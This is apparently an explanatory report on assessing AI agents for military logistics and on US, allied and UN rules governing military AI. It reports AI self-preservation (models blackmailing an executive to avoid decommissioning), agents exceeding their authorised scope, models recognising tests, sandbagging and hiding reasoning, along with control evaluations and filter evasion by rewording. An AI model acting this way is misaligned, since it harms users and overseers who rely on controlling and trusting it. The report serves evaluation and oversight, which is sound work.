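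CNAS also expects a misaligned system's errors to add up. Suppose a depot's weekly deliveries are 5 per cent too large or too small at random. After 20 weeks, its stock will typically be off by about 22 per cent of a week's supply. If every delivery is instead 5 per cent too small, the depot will be a whole week's supply short by then.

Much of the evidence comes from experiments with models from 2025. Anthropic placed leading models in a simulated company, where they regularly blackmailed an executive to avoid being decommissioned. Critics called the scenario unrealistic, and CNAS acknowledged in March 2026 that models had behaved less badly in real use. That became less reassuring in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for a test.

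In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Reuters. Outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was without knowing how often it happened, but a supply agent that exceeds its authority could place orders or change records without permission. OpenAI found the problem before release, but an army can't count on every developer to test as thoroughly or to hold back a product.

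Some models can also detect when they are being tested. On some misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's output indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more. An assessor should treat such a model rather like an adaptive enemy, because 300 good results in tests that it recognises are weak evidence of how it will behave in the field.

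Apollo Research wants agencies to test whether models disable their oversight, copy out their own weights, deliberately underperform or lie. These tests can miss things, so it also wants "control evaluations", which check whether the safeguards would contain a misaligned model that nobody had detected. CNAS proposes giving a red team the same powers as the model. A brigade could do this by giving an officer exactly the fuel agent's tools and permissions and asking the officer to leave a battalion without fuel before anyone notices. If the officer succeeds, the brigade should change the harness, however well the model has behaved. Apollo runs deception tests itself and would benefit if they became compulsory, but a brigade could run the red-team exercise without outside experts.

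CNAS warns that if buyers reject a model because its written reasoning reveals bad intentions, developers may train their models to hide such reasoning. Buyers would then lose a warning sign without getting better behaviour.

CNAS thinks misalignment may be more likely in military use, because war produces situations that training didn't cover and because military work sometimes requires secrecy and deception. This is plausible, but CNAS notes that little research has examined whether military settings make models misbehave more.

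### Small tools with little authority

Most of these worries concern capable agents with wide powers, which a lot of supply work doesn't need. A model that turns a message into a list of quantities, with no tools and no memory of earlier requests, has few ways to pursue a goal of its own. The staff write the objective that an optimiser minimises, so even if they choose the wrong one, they can read it.

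This is a good reply for routine fuel and water deliveries, but what a system is allowed to control matters more than how narrow its task is. The Patriot, for example, was a very narrow tool that controlled missiles.

Keeping a useful tool limited is also hard. CNAS expects pressure to relax the limits as models improve, because a model with more data and access can do more for its users. A busy officer may get tired of copying the agent's figures into the stock database and ask to have the agent do it. A month later, the agent may be placing small orders as well. Each change looks harmless, but after a few, the brigade is relying on an agent that nobody has assessed in its current form. The assessor can prevent this by assessing the agent as a new system whenever it gains a tool or permission.

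### What the American rules require

The main US rule on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It is meant to make failures of autonomous weapons less likely and less harmful. Commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when such a weapon uses force, but Liang notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The Pentagon can waive the directive. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision that would require the Pentagon to give notice of any waiver.

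The directive covers weapons, so it applies to a drone that picks out and attacks fuel trucks but not to an agent that plans the trucks' routes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that selects targets should also count as a weapon system. The directive still wouldn't cover supply software if that change were made.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive and required it to review the directive every year. The deadline for the update was 3 September, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check whether a newer version has replaced it.

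The memorandum covers all AI in national security, including supply. It requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it orders standard methods for testing them. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help the assessor, because the version in use will be the one that passed the test. But it also means that a developer that discovers a dangerous fault can't fix it immediately.

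In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by CNAS, the Pentagon accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That could be a reasonable judgement about a tool that drafts stock reports, but applying it to all military software is much too broad.

The Pentagon's rules for AI-written software are stricter. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026, developers have had to treat such code as unverified. A person has to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security, and the team has to record which models and versions it used. If a supply drone's flight software fails, investigators could use these records to find other programs written with the same model.

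According to CNAS, Congress has also set requirements in three sections of the defence act for fiscal 2026. The Pentagon must develop a standard framework for assessing models and set up a senior committee on advanced AI, and the intelligence agencies must set standards for testing models before buying them.

The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 goes further. It would require autonomous weapons and military AI to include a way for people to intervene, a fail-safe that gives them manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. It would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could provide the pooled results that a single brigade can't collect. The House committee's draft is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. When both drafts were finished in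 June, Liang was unsure whether the Senate's version would become law.

### Who enforces them

The Pentagon mostly enforces these rules on itself. Its guidelines for responsible AI come from a 2021 memo, which isn't binding in the way a formal instruction is. Four of the ten officials in the GAO's survey said their project's requirements didn't align with the guidelines. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most of the officials' teams had taken at least the first steps towards following the guidelines.

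The Pentagon office that is supposed to help had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI. A council meant to share experience between departments didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but officials had told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

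A brigade therefore can't assume that somebody in Washington has already assessed its fuel agent, and it will often have to do most of the testing itself.

### Allies, China and the United Nations

NATO's members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability and traceability, but each country decides how to apply them. The European Union's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

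In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China wanted to ban only "unacceptable" ones and listed their features, among them that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict very little. Meanwhile, according to CNAS, the Chinese military has been looking to integrate language models across its command and intelligence systems.

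UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want a ban or regulation. But Solomon points out that the UN talks are slow and have produced nothing binding. The talks are also about weapons, so a treaty would probably have little effect on supply agents.

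### Terms of use and misuse filters

Developers set their own rules for how customers may use their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons, partly because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the technology isn't reliable enough. The US government is trying to remove such limits. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

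NSPM-11 also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, takes this to include companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum is less explicit, but a company that insisted on such limits would be taking a considerable risk. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's references to civil liberties as lip service.

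A commander needs to know that the planning software will work in an emergency, and its developer shouldn't be able to veto a lawful fuel delivery. But the developer knows a lot about where its model fails. If it advises against a use because of poor test results, the assessor should want to see those results, even if the contract allows that use.

Terms of use don't stop hostile users, so developers also use filters that block requests for help with weapons. A determined user can often get past them by rewording a request or disguising its purpose, as the Yemeni rocket builders did. If a filter blocks 90 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 22 times has a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Filters still slow these users down, and repeated attempts can draw the developer's attention to an account.

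Filters also work poorly because an American engineer and a Yemeni rocket builder may ask the same question about guidance software. The developer has to know who they are to treat them differently. An army should therefore get a version with filters that suit its work and control who can log in to it. The assessor should test that version with requests about ammunition and explosives, because the public version may refuse them.

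### The dispute over the new command

The argument about speed and caution is now mostly about two projects that Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. One is Autonomous Warfare Command, a proposed headquarters, led by a four-star officer, that would combine the military's scattered work on drones and robots. The other is Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, plans to send the president a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working in an initial form by 1 October 2027. The team's leaders intend to consult Congress about special buying powers by the end of December. They note that the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary laws.

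Accounts differ on whether Congress must authorise the command. Vincent reports that a new command of this kind needs a law to authorise it. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it under an existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may require legislation. The Senate committee's draft bill includes a similar command with more limited buying powers.

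Hegseth argues that war now changes faster than the Pentagon's procedures. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, he said the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system that can adapt, rather than for any one type of drone. He wants engineers and businesses to work with the troops, and front-line units to get more money and make more of the decisions.

His memo on defences against drones, signed two days earlier, shows what this could mean in practice. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using a new system. Services must accept one another's test results, and approvers will issue temporary permits when tests suggest a low or manageable risk.

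This is sensible up to a point. Waiting a year for a perfect defence leaves a base undefended in the meantime, and repeating an identical test wastes time. But a test in the desert is poor evidence of how a system will work in a forest under heavy jamming, and an overworked approver could easily miss the difference.

In *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026), Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense argues that the new command's purpose is to cut out the oversight that autonomous systems badly need. Hegseth had suggested testing weapons on the battlefield where feasible. An anonymous former Pentagon official expected "a fiasco financially". These are predictions about a command that doesn't exist yet, but the GAO's findings give some reason to take them seriously, since the Pentagon is already struggling to oversee its current AI projects.

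The objection to Meridian is about its leaders, who are Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of the drone maker Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. Mint's *How Trump Plans To Use Elon Musk At Pentagon For Future Wars* lists a $4.16 billion Space Force deal for SpaceX and a $642 million Marine Corps contract for Anduril. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, supervises the project, according to ABC Color's *El Pentágono incluye a Elon Musk en el diseño de armas* (2026). Meridian's report is due on 28 January 2027.

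Whoever defines what the military lacks can steer it towards their own products without signing a contract. This gives Musk and Luckey a conflict of interest, even though they know a great deal about building such systems and Meridian only makes proposals. The Pentagon could reduce the conflict by publishing the report and having people with no stake in these companies write the tests for anything the report recommends.

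Resupply would be a good place to try Hegseth's approach. The Army plans to speed up work on autonomous resupply boats so that units get them by fiscal 2028. It could load the first boats with sandbags instead of ammunition and learn from each one that runs aground. Testing an attack drone on the battlefield is much harder to justify, because its first serious error may kill bystanders.
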